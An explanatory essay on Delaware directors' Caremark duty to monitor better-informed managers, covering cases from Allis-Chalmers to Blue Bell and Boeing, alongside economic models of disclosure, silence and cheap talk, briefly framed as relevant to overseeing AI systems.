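# Company directors' duty to stay informed, and what it teaches about overseeing better-informed people and AI systems

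## The directors' duty to oversee managers who know more than they do

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors to direct the business. The directors appoint and pay the chief executive, approve the largest transactions, such as mergers, and supervise the managers who do everything else. In a large company, most directors are outsiders with other jobs. They meet for a few hours at a time, and nearly everything they know about the company comes from papers that its managers prepare. Delaware courts have been deciding since 1963 what directors must do to learn of wrongdoing inside the company. Under the resulting *Caremark duty*, named after a 1996 case, directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system and must attend to what it shows.

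The duty is one response to the general problem of detecting what a better-informed person is hiding. Regulators of AI developers face the same problem, as do people supervising AI systems whose work they can't fully understand. In what follows, the *overseer* is the person or body supervising with less information, and the *agent* is the better-informed party being supervised. *Concealment* covers withholding or distorting information the overseer would need, and also choosing not to gather it, as when a manager never orders a safety test and so has no bad result to hide.

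Delaware law governs what directors owe any company incorporated there, even one that does no business in the state, and many large American public companies are incorporated there. The state has a commercial interest in keeping them, so many people other than the parties follow its rulings on directors' liability. In Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), the lawyer Frank Favia suggested that Delaware's courts could lose their edge over Nevada and Texas if a ruling made directors' jobs harder.

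### From trusting employees to building a reporting system

The Delaware Supreme Court faced this problem in a price-fixing case. Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment. It had more than 31,000 employees, 24 plants and annual sales above $500 million, and it let department managers set most prices. Starting in 1956, some of its employees conspired with other manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids to electric utilities and government agencies. The company and four employees, none of them directors, pleaded guilty. Shareholders then sued the directors for the company's losses.

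The board had fourteen members, four of them company officers. It met every month except October to review financial and operating data, and each year it reviewed the departments' profit goals. It did not set the prices of particular products. Its members first learned of possible price-fixing from newspapers in the summer of 1959, when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power supplier, proposed an investigation of identical bids. Singleton, the director in charge of the group that contained the offending division, investigated and found nothing. The company's lawyers found reason to suspect a crime only after a grand jury subpoenaed employees that November.

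The shareholders could not show that any director had known of the wrongdoing, so they argued that the board should have had a system to detect it. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co*, Wolcott (1963), writing for the court, rejected this argument. He held that directors of such a large company could rely on their subordinates' honesty until something made them suspicious, and until then had no duty to operate "a corporate system of espionage to ferret out wrongdoing". He added that directors could still be liable for recklessly trusting an obviously untrustworthy employee or ignoring obvious danger signs.

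The shareholders thought that decrees from 1937 should have alerted the directors. Allis-Chalmers and nine other companies had consented to these decrees, which forbade them to fix prices on certain equipment. Three of the directors knew of the decrees, and all three had satisfied themselves that the company had done nothing wrong and had consented only to avoid the expense of a fight. Wolcott concluded that the decrees were "notice of nothing". But the three directors' reassurance came from inside the company. Singleton, one of the three, had consulted its general counsel and checked his own department, and the other two had learned of the decrees in conversation with him.

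Under *Graham*, directors need not look for wrongdoing until they suspect it. The rule is sensible because a board that treated every employee as a likely criminal would have little time for anything else. But it has a clear weakness when the people directors might suspect also control what the directors see. Careful concealment then keeps the directors from suspecting anything, and the rule doesn't blame them for failing to look.

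Chancellor Allen (1996) closed part of that gap in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. He sat in the Court of Chancery, the Delaware trial court for corporate disputes. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, and much of its revenue came from the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Federal law forbade it to pay anyone for referring patients covered by those programmes. It paid physicians for consulting and research, and some of them prescribed its products. These contracts were lawful in themselves, but they obviously left room for kickbacks. In August 1994 a grand jury charged that Caremark had paid a Minneapolis physician more than $1.1 million to induce him to distribute a growth hormone it marketed. The company eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total to the government,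 insurers and others.

Allen did not believe directors could still say, as *Graham* seemed to allow, that they need no system for gathering information unless they have grounds for suspicion. He read *Graham* as holding only that directors who have no grounds to suspect deception do no wrong merely by assuming that employees are honest. He gave three reasons for not reading it more broadly. First, the Delaware Supreme Court had come to take the board's role much more seriously, above all in takeover cases. Second, a board cannot supervise without relevant and timely information. Third, the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had raised the penalties for corporate crime while offering reductions to companies with programmes to detect it, and no sensible director could ignore this.

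Allen concluded from this that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system the board considers adequate. The system should bring appropriate information to the board in time and as part of ordinary operations, whether or not anyone is suspicious. Allen left the level of detail to the directors' business judgment. He also accepted that even a rationally designed system would not rule out lawbreaking or always keep senior officers from being misled.

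Caremark's controls show how little assurance an oversight system can give. Lawyers reviewed its guide to contracts with physicians roughly once a year. It had an internal audit plan, and in 1993 it added a confidential hotline for reporting illegal conduct. In February 1993 its outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, told a board committee that it saw no material weaknesses in the company's controls. If the Minnesota indictment was right, the payments to the physician continued throughout that year. Allen nevertheless thought it very unlikely that the directors had breached their duty. They would be liable for failing to know only if there had been "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", such as making no attempt at all to have a reasonable system. He argued that such a demanding test for liability makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards while still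 prompting them to do the job in good faith.

### *Stone v. Ritter* and the meaning of bad faith

For ten years the duty rested on one trial judge's opinion, until the Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in a case about AmSouth, a bank with some 600 branches across six southeastern states. In 2000 a lawyer, Louis Hamric, and an investment adviser, Victor Nance, asked a Tennessee branch to open accounts for investors in what they described as overseas medical clinics. The two were running a Ponzi scheme, and Nance had drawn in more than forty of his own clients. The scheme collapsed in March 2002, when the monthly interest stopped. American banks must file a Suspicious Activity Report when they have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal funds. According to federal prosecutors, at least one AmSouth employee had suspected Hamric in 2000, yet the bank did not file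 its reports in time. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties in 2004.

The shareholders who sued conceded that no warning had reached the directors, but argued that the board had never set up proper controls. A report by the accounting firm KPMG, which their own complaint incorporated, weakened this argument. It described an officer responsible for compliance with the bank-secrecy law, a compliance department of nineteen people, a corporate security department under a former Secret Service agent, and a committee to oversee suspicious activity. The officer had made a presentation to the board in each of the previous five years, and the board's audit committee reviewed the programme every quarter. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Justice Holland (2006) upheld the dismissal of the suit, writing that the plaintiffs were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

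Holland recognised two kinds of failure. Directors may have "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or they may have a system and have "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". Two kinds of lawsuit follow from this:

- A *system claim* alleges that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a board-level reporting system.
- A *red-flag claim* alleges that directors saw clear warnings of illegality or serious harm and consciously ignored them.

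Holland's words about monitoring are somewhat broader than the usual red-flag claim, since they would also cover directors who set up a reporting system and then deliberately never read its reports. Both claims are necessary, because if directors could be liable only for warnings they had seen, they would be safest arranging to see none. The system claim makes that arrangement a wrong in itself.

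Either claim requires *bad faith*, which here means conscious disregard of a known duty. The directors must have known that they were not doing their job. The definition comes from litigation over the Walt Disney Company, decided earlier in 2006. In the passage that Open Casebook reprints, the Delaware Supreme Court placed such misconduct between ordinary disloyalty, where a director puts a personal interest ahead of the company's, and gross negligence, which is extreme carelessness. It is worse than carelessness, even though the director may gain nothing from it.

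The distinction determines whether directors can owe damages. *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith* (2009) recounts that in 1986 Delaware's legislature let companies add a charter clause freeing directors from damages for breaching the *duty of care*, the duty to act with reasonable attention. Many companies, perhaps most, adopted one. But the statute does not let a charter excuse disloyalty or acts that are not in good faith. Allen had discussed oversight as part of the duty of care. Holland placed it under the *duty of loyalty*, reasoning that a director cannot be loyal to a company unless she believes in good faith that her actions serve its interests. If the oversight duty had covered only carelessness, directors at any company with such a clause would have owed no damages for breaching it. Basing the duty on loyalty kept damages available, but plaintiffs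 had to prove what was in the directors' minds.

### How an oversight claim reaches a court

In these cases the company is harmed, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board ordinarily decides whether to sue. In a *derivative suit*, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, often against those same directors. Delaware restricts these suits because they take that decision away from the board. The shareholder must either demand that the board bring the claim and show that the board wrongfully refused, or explain why the directors could not consider a demand impartially, which would make it futile.

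In oversight cases, shareholders usually argue that asking the board to sue would be futile, because the directors face "a substantial likelihood of liability" and so cannot fairly decide whether to sue themselves. If the charter clause means the directors would owe no damages for carelessness, evidence of carelessness does not make them partial. Shareholders must therefore allege particular facts that point to bad faith, and they must do so before they can question witnesses or compel the company to hand over its files, apart from a limited right to inspect company records. They have to show what the board knew while having less information than the board, which itself had less than the managers.

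This early step is the *pleading stage*. The judge assumes that the well-pleaded allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences from them, and decides only whether the case may go on. Most oversight suits in Delaware end at this stage, as The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025) notes. A handful settle, including the suit against Boeing's directors, which settled for $237.5 million. The Meta trial lasted one day. The parties then settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025), so the court never ruled on whether the directors had ignored warnings about the misuse of users' data.

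These opinions are seriously limited as lessons in oversight because, when a judge lets a case proceed, the story in the opinion is mostly the plaintiffs', and a later trial may contradict it. For example, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell that followed a fatal listeria outbreak, the Delaware Supreme Court found that the complaint supported a fair inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. At the trial in February 2026, the former chief executive testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed safety and sanitation reports (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). Another executive testified that the same chief executive had shut down further testing after a possible contamination in 2011 (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026).

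The judges in the three founding cases had different kinds of evidence. Wolcott had evidence from a hearing and depositions, although the four employees who had pleaded guilty refused to answer some questions and the court would not order the company to produce more of its files. Allen was approving a settlement that both sides wanted, and he cautioned that his account of the facts should not be given the weight of findings made after a trial. Holland worked from the complaint and the documents it relied on.

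### Why escaping liability does not prove good oversight

AmSouth's directors won, but their reporting system had not worked. The Treasury's financial-crime bureau determined that the bank's programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight" and that reporting to management was materially deficient, findings that AmSouth neither admitted nor denied. The trial judge who dismissed the suit thought that, in hindsight, the controls had unquestionably been inadequate, and described a case in which information was not reaching the board. These findings are consistent with the ruling, because the bureau was assessing whether the programme worked and the courts were deciding whether the directors had knowingly neglected their duties.

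The cases therefore set a minimum below which directors may have to pay. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* advised clients after *Stone* that boards should still follow best practices, even though avoiding liability requires less. A board could copy AmSouth's committees and annual presentations, be reasonably safe from a lawsuit, and still miss a Ponzi scheme. Likewise, a claim that survives dismissal does not prove that the missing committee or report would have prevented the harm.

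The cases show oversight failing at four points. To uncover concealed facts, an overseer must first decide what the agent has to report. The Allis-Chalmers board saw profit goals and operating data, but the crime concerned prices. The route a report takes also matters. The director who looked into the identical bids ran the group under suspicion, and the useful news came from a customer through the newspapers. Somebody must then recognise a warning in the information, which is harder than it looks afterwards. The decrees of 1937 could be read as an old nuisance settled to save money or as a sign of how the industry did business. Finally, people need reasons to report what they know and to ask about what they do not, even when a company has a department to receive reports, as AmSouth did when somebody there suspected Hamric in 2000.

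## When an informed agent's silence should count as bad news

Directors who hear nothing about a risk cannot tell from the silence alone whether managers have found no problem or are hiding one. Economists have found that how much an overseer can infer from silence depends mostly on how likely the agent is to have evidence and whether the overseer can check that evidence.

### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes of apples. A box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. He can print the exact number on the box, print something vague such as "at least six", or leave the box blank. He can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

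Suppose buyers start by assuming that a blank box holds the average, 50 apples. A seller with more than 50 then gains by printing the number. That leaves only boxes of 50 or fewer blank, and buyers who realise this cut their estimate to 25. A seller with 30 apples, who gained by leaving his box blank when the estimate was 50, now gains by labelling it. The estimate falls to about 12, then to 6, and settles only when buyers assume that a blank box is empty. Buyers treat vague labels with the same suspicion, reading "at least six" as exactly six because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". Economists call this chain of inferences *unravelling*. It leads the seller to disclose nearly everything, even when the news is poor and no law requires it.

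Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may hide any of them but may not alter them. The buyer suspects that anything left out is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom had to exclude the case in which the buyer has resolved to ignore every report. The salesman then has no reason to make an informative one, and neither can do better by changing alone. Milgrom thought it unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore precise information that bears on the purchase, but a board that never reads its papers would be doing the same thing.

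Unravelling appeals to overseers because it needs no investigators. The overseer only has to assume the worst about anything an agent leaves out, and agents with decent results will come forward to avoid being mistaken for agents with bad ones. The method therefore fails when honest agents have no evidence to disclose. An Allis-Chalmers manager who was not fixing prices could hardly have proved it to the board. Honest managers and conspirators would both have said nothing about price-fixing, so the directors could not have used silence to tell them apart.

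Grossman had a partial answer for qualities that nobody can easily verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down. A seller can therefore offer a full warranty against breakdown, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less. Agents who cannot prove that their work is sound can likewise agree to pay if it fails. This works for a car but much less well for a food company whose product might kill someone, because no manager could compensate for the loss.

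### When the agent may have no evidence

In the apple example, everyone knows that the seller has counted. Managers can often say that they don't know either. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but would not help a competitor. He explained that investors cannot be sure managers have a forecast, and managers without one cannot prove that they lack one.

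A small example shows how much protection this doubt gives. Suppose a safety test produces a score between 0 and 1, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. The agent has a score with probability *p*. An agent with a score can show it or hide it but can't fake it, and an agent without one can only stay silent. The agent wants the overseer's estimate of safety to be as high as possible.

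Call the overseer's estimate after silence *t*. An agent whose score is above *t* does better by showing it, and an agent whose score is below *t* does better by hiding it. Silence therefore comes from two groups:

- Agents with no score. They make up 1 − *p* of all agents, and their average safety is ½.
- Agents hiding a score below *t*. They make up *p* × *t* of all agents, and their average safety is *t*/2.

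The overseer's estimate is right only if it equals the average across everyone who is silent:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives the quadratic *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and its positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

| Chance that the agent has a score (*p*) | Agents hide scores below (*t*) | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide a score |
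|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When *p* is 0.5, most silent agents have nothing to report, and a fair overseer lowers the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.41. When *p* is 0.99, nine in ten silent agents are concealing what they know. As *p* approaches 1, *t* approaches 0 and the result becomes Grossman's. Smith shows in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the pattern does not depend on equally likely scores. Any continuous distribution of values has exactly one such cut-off, and it lies below the average.

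Agents move towards full disclosure only slowly, though, as *p* rises. When *p* is close to 1, *t* is roughly the square root of 1 − *p*, so to halve the range of scores that agents hide, the overseer must cut the chance of a genuine excuse to about a quarter of what it was. The hidden scores are always the worst ones. Even at *p* = 0.99, agents with evidence hide the bottom 9 per cent of results, which is where an overseer worried about a rare disaster most needs to look. Reading silence correctly gives the overseer an accurate average, but somebody still has to ask for the scores to find out which silent agent is dangerous.

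An overseer who judges silent agents too favorably will see fewer bad results. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the overseer treats silent agents as average, at 0.5. Agents then hide every score below 0.5, instead of only those below 0.24. The true average among silent agents is about 0.30, so the overseer overrates them.

Agents may also keep quiet because disclosure would harm them, for example by handing a trade secret to a competitor. Smith also covers this case, which goes back to work by Robert Verrecchia in 1983. If every agent has a score and loses an amount *c* by showing it, then in the uniform example agents hide scores below 2*c*. A loss of 0.1 keeps everyone who scores below 0.2 quiet. A confidential route to the board would help by reducing this loss, but more testing would not, since everyone has already been tested.

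### Making sure that evidence exists

A reporting system can apply this model by requiring tests on a schedule that the directors know. If a factory must test its equipment every Monday, a missing result on Tuesday is suspicious in itself, because the schedule raises *p*. If the factory tests only when a manager chooses to, a missing result means little.

The model treats *p*, the chance that the agent is informed, as fixed. Real managers can often lower it by stopping the tests. A Blue Bell executive testified that the company's chief executive did this. If *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the estimate after silence rises from 0.24 to 0.41, and a manager with no results can truthfully say so.

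A manager gains nothing on average from making tests rarer if the overseer knows about the change and adjusts for it, because the average estimate across all agents stays at 0.5 whatever *p* is. Agents with bad results or no results look better, but fewer agents have good results to show. So a manager gains from stopping the tests when the overseer doesn't notice, or when the manager already suspects what the tests would find. In the second case, the cancellation is itself evidence of a problem. An overseer should treat an unexplained cancellation much as a buyer treats a blank box, and preferably should not let the person whose work is being tested decide whether to cancel.

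Knowing what evidence exists therefore helps an overseer a good deal, even if the overseer doesn't know what the evidence shows. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. A board could get some of this knowledge from a dated list of the tests that managers have ordered. Directors could then easily see when a result was missing, which they can't do if they never knew to expect a report.

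Leaks also make silence riskier for the agent, but their effect is mixed. Schaefer (2022) extended Dye's model to include them and found that more frequent leaks make it harder for managers to hide information but also strengthen their incentive to try. If leaks are common and none has occurred, investors think better of a silent company, which gives managers more reason to stay silent. In the safety example, suppose *p* is 0.9 and half of all hidden scores leak in full, with no penalty for having hidden them. The leaks raise the cut-off from 0.24 to 0.30, so agents try to hide more scores. But because half of those scores come out anyway, the share of all agents who succeed in hiding one falls from about 22 per cent to 13 per cent. The overseer is better informed overall, but should still not assume that all is well because nothing has leaked. Schaefer also found that adverse market reactions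 discipline managers less when those managers care about the long-term share price, because they can respond to a leak by disclosing the information.

### Statements that nobody can check

So far we have assumed that the agent can hide evidence but not falsify it. But much of what managers tell a board consists of forecasts, opinions about colleagues and assurances that problems are under control. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much of it a sensible listener can believe. The informed party reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and under their assumptions the listener does better as the two parties' preferences move closer together. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later found mistakes in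 the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

Suppose again that the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The overseer wants to give a rating equal to the truth, and the agent wants a rating 0.1 higher. The overseer can't trust an exact figure, because the agent would add 0.1 to any figure the overseer would believe. But the agent can credibly say "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The overseer then gives the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the agent wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The agent therefore prefers 0.15 when the truth is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so it never gains by using the wrong word.

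If the agent wants a rating only 0.01 too high, as many as seven grades are credible. Once the gap reaches 0.25, no grades are credible and the overseer learns nothing. The grades also cover unequal ranges. In the two-word example, the range for "low" is less than half as wide as the range for "high", so the overseer learns more from an unflattering statement than from a flattering one.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* notes that cheap talk can reveal everything when the two parties have the same interests, but is no more informative than meaningless babble when one party's gain is exactly the other's loss.

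Evidence works in nearly the opposite way. Grossman's seller wants as much of the buyers' money as he can get and doesn't care about their welfare, yet he ends up telling them the truth because they can count the apples. A conflict of interest therefore does much more harm when the overseer relies on assurances than when it relies on things it can check. A director who hears that a plant is "well run" would often do better to ask for the record that would show it.

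*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes checkable evidence and lying without consequence as the two ends of a continuum. Most real reports fall somewhere between them. A manager can shade a sales forecast with almost no risk. Forging a laboratory certificate is a crime and may require an accomplice, so a board can trust the certificate more than the forecast, though not completely.

### Why a harsher monitor may hear less

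If closer interests produce better information, perhaps a board should be friendly to its chief executive. Adams and Ferreira made a version of this argument in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). They note that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also gives the board information it can use to interfere. An independent board monitors him more closely, so he may prefer to withhold information from it. Shareholders can then be better off with a board that is friendlier to management than they would otherwise choose.

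Suppose a chief executive gains 2 from the board's good advice and loses 10 if it overrules him on a project he cares about. He will share his information only if doing so raises the chance of being overruled by less than 20 percentage points. He will therefore tell a mild board that would overrule him one time in ten, and that board can sometimes stop the project. A tough board that would overrule him three times in ten never stops it, because he doesn't tell them about it.

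This seems to conflict with Grossman and Milgrom, whose overseers get the truth by assuming the worst. I think the two are compatible, because they concern different kinds of toughness.

Grossman's buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, whereas the tough board in Adams and Ferreira's model is hard on a chief executive who shares information. Adams and Ferreira's argument is strongest when the chief executive can keep quiet without arousing suspicion. A board can be strict about scheduled test results, because it would notice if managers withheld them. It has more reason to be gentle with a manager who brings it a half-formed worry, because it would never otherwise have known about it.

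### How sceptical people are in practice

All of these results assume that the overseer draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory game between a sender and a receiver. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

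Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. If unravelling had worked perfectly, they would have reported every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 when a sender stayed silent. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. Suppose, for example, that senders hide every 1 and 2, so that the right guess after silence is 1.5. If receivers guess 2, a sender with a 1 gains by hiding it and a sender with a 2 loses nothing, so neither has a reason to speak.

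Receivers in the experiment were not sceptical enough when they lacked repeated feedback, and directors usually lack it too. Directors seldom find out what managers left out of last quarter's papers, and when they do, it may be years later and because of a disaster. They also have a harder task than the receivers, who knew for certain that the sender had a number. But directors have business experience and can ask questions, which the receivers could not. A VoxEU column on the experiment urged policymakers to help customers understand "the sound of silence". A board secretary could do something similar for directors by listing the reports that did not arrive.

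People also tend to be more honest than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006) reports cheap-talk experiments in which senders revealed more than predicted and receivers relied on them more. Smith points out that, outside the laboratory, managers often disclose bad news, and more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. He suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear a lawsuit if they delay. Smith also doubts that Dye's model fits earnings forecasts, since a company almost certainly has some useful information about its own earnings. He thinks it fits drug trials better, because outsiders cannot predict when the results will arrive.

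### Forged evidence and overloaded overseers

Stricter testing lowers the safety score an overseer infers from silence, so an agent with a bad result gains more by forging a good one. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.05 and could forge a score of 0.9. When *p* is 0.5, the overseer's estimate after silence is 0.41, and forging raises it by 0.49. When *p* is 0.99, the estimate after silence is only 0.09, and forging raises it by 0.81. An overseer who introduces a strict testing schedule therefore also needs to protect the results, for instance by having the laboratory send them directly to someone other than the manager whose plant it tested.

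Evidence is of little use to an overseer who cannot understand it. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. To explain the contribution properly, the doctor might have to give the patient four years of medical training. Saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is much quicker, but the patient cannot check it. Directors without technical training face the same choice between evidence they can't follow and a summary they can't verify. A manager who gives them only the summary may therefore not be trying to deceive them.

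Lack of time has a similar effect. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. Suppose a manager has run twenty tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the board has time for three. The best three will average about 0.90, while all twenty average about 0.5. Directors who know there were twenty tests can correct for this by assuming that none of the other seventeen beat the three they saw, but directors who believe there were only three will think the plant is excellent. If the directors had picked three at random, the scores would have averaged about 0.5, and the manager could not have improved them by choosing what to show.

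## Deciding what must reach the board

Directors can limit managers' choice of what to show them by deciding in advance which documents managers must send and when, and which events they must report at once. Two Delaware opinions, one about an ice cream maker and the other about an airliner maker, describe boards that had made no such rule about the danger that could hurt their companies most. According to the shareholders who sued, managers at both companies collected warnings while the directors heard mostly good news.

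### What Blue Bell's managers knew and what its directors heard

Blue Bell Creameries makes little besides ice cream. In 2015 it had plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. Paul Kruse, whose grandfather had turned the company around after 1919, became chief executive in 2004 and also chairman in 2014, so he led the board whose job was to supervise him. Early in 2015, Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria made eight adults ill in Kansas and Texas, and three of them died. The company recalled every product, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

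Jack Marchand, a shareholder, asked for the board's minutes through a *books-and-records inspection*. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders this right to obtain certain company documents. Marchand then sued. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), then Delaware's chief justice, compared the minutes with what managers knew. Because the case was at the pleading stage, he took Marchand's specific allegations as true.

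Government inspectors had been finding problems for years. In July 2009 the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons and wafers at the Texas plant, and told Kruse directly. Its inspectors returned in May 2010 and notified him of ten violations, including another drip. They also saw a spider and its web near the ingredients. The state health department found faults at the Alabama plant every year from 2010 to 2014, and inspectors in Oklahoma found in March 2012 that the plant there was not taking the steps needed to minimise contamination. Laboratory tests then began to indicate listeria. Blue Bell had five positive tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, some on consecutive samples, which suggested that the cleaning was not working.

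The minutes show how little of this the directors heard:

| Board meeting | What managers already had | What the minutes contain |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2014 | Two positive reports from the Oklahoma plant in the previous ten days | Nothing about listeria |
| April 29, 2014 | More positives from Oklahoma that month, and three coliform counts far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and "a good report" from Texas's environmental regulator |
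| September 30, 2014 | A growing run of positive listeria tests | A remark that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Notice, six days earlier, that state health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | A limited recall, begun two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

Nobody had to lie to produce this record. The environmental regulator may well have been satisfied and the audit successful. The directors were like Milgrom's buyer, who sees only the items the salesman picks out, except that they had not learned to be suspicious of the selection.

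### Why passing inspections was not oversight

The Court of Chancery had dismissed Marchand's suit in 2018. The trial judge pointed to a sanitation manual, written procedures for complaints, an outside laboratory, an outside auditor, regular government inspections and management's regular reports to the board on operations. In his view, Blue Bell plainly had a monitoring system, and Marchand was really complaining that it had not worked well. Under *Caremark*, a poorly working system is not enough to make directors liable.

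Strine reversed the decision. He agreed that courts should not grade a board's system after the fact, but he thought the trial judge had looked at the wrong system. Managers learned about food safety from the manuals and inspections. Marchand claimed that the directors had made no effort to ensure that this information reached them. They had no committee on food safety, no procedure requiring managers to keep them informed about it, and no regular date for discussing it. As a result, managers received warnings that do not appear in the minutes, and the board received favourable information without the reports that contradicted it.

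The directors replied that Blue Bell had to meet federal and state food rules, and that the government regularly inspected its plants and gave management the results. Strine answered that ordinary regulatory requirements are not usually aimed at the board, and that complying with them showed only that managers were following certain standard rules "in a nominal way". The facts of the case strengthen his point. Inspectors repeatedly found drips, open tanks and dirty rooms, and they told the people in charge of the plants. But more inspections would not have informed the board, because the findings stopped with Kruse.

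The directors also stressed that managers regularly spoke to them about operations. Strine found this answer "telling", because managers at any company will mention some operational matter at every board meeting, and if that were enough, no board could fail the test. He held that directors must try to put in place a reasonable system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks, and he called food safety at Blue Bell "essential and mission critical". Later cases have taken from this phrase the term *mission-critical risk*, meaning a risk so central to the business that the board itself must receive reports on it.

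Letting managers choose what to report to the board is dangerous even when they are honest. A manager who has just ordered a thorough clean may believe that he has dealt with a positive test and that it is not worth the directors' time. A manager who fears for his job will keep quiet about the same test, and in both cases the directors hear nothing. If managers must send the board a list of every positive result on a fixed date, both have to report the test, and the directors can treat a missing list as a warning.

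### Boeing's committees and the 737 MAX

Boeing's board had a much larger formal oversight structure than Blue Bell's, including five standing committees and an annual ranking of the company's risks. The shareholders alleged that none of this covered whether the aeroplanes were safe to fly.

In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Zurn (2021), a judge on the Court of Chancery, decided in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* whether shareholders could sue the directors for the company's losses. Like Strine, she worked from the complaint and the company's own documents.

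Boeing was losing orders to Airbus, and in 2011 it chose to put larger engines on its existing 737, which was quicker than designing a new aeroplane. The engines had to sit differently on the wings, which tended to tilt the nose too far up. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The final version of MCAS could act on the reading of a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft, which birds, lightning or freezing weather could disrupt. If the sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push it down, and could do so repeatedly, as it did in both crashes.

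Three people who were at the August 2011 board meeting recalled that no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The directors asked about engine options, schedules and contract penalties, approved the project, and gave the chief executive authority to settle the final design without returning to them. No committee had aircraft safety in its charter, and the full board had no regular agenda item on it. The audit committee oversaw risk in general, but it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the start of the project until regulators grounded the aircraft. John Briggs, a former director who retired in 2011, said the board lacked "any tools to oversee" safety. Southwest, Delta, United and several other U.S. airlines had board-level arrangements for overseeing it.

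Boeing employees could also take concerns about its aircraft to an internal Safety Review Board, but middle managers ran it and it had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX warned the head of the programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aeroplane. He said he had seen the military halt operations over less serious safety problems, and the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Some such complaints reached senior managers, but none reached the board of directors.

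### What Boeing's directors learned between the crashes

The Lion Air crash was in newspapers around the world, so the directors knew about it without any internal system, but they lacked a reliable account of its cause. Within about a week, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had concluded that the risk was unacceptable. It estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the existing fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years on average. Boeing's own analysis was consistent with the FAA's.

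Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the directors about the crash a week after it happened. In a half-page email, he mentioned a damaged airspeed indicator and said the fleet was safe, but left out MCAS and its dependence on one sensor. On November 12 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the new software. A director forwarded Muilenburg a news summary and assumed he would brief the board. In a memo the next day, Muilenburg called the article's main claim "categorically false" and blamed the Lion Air crew.

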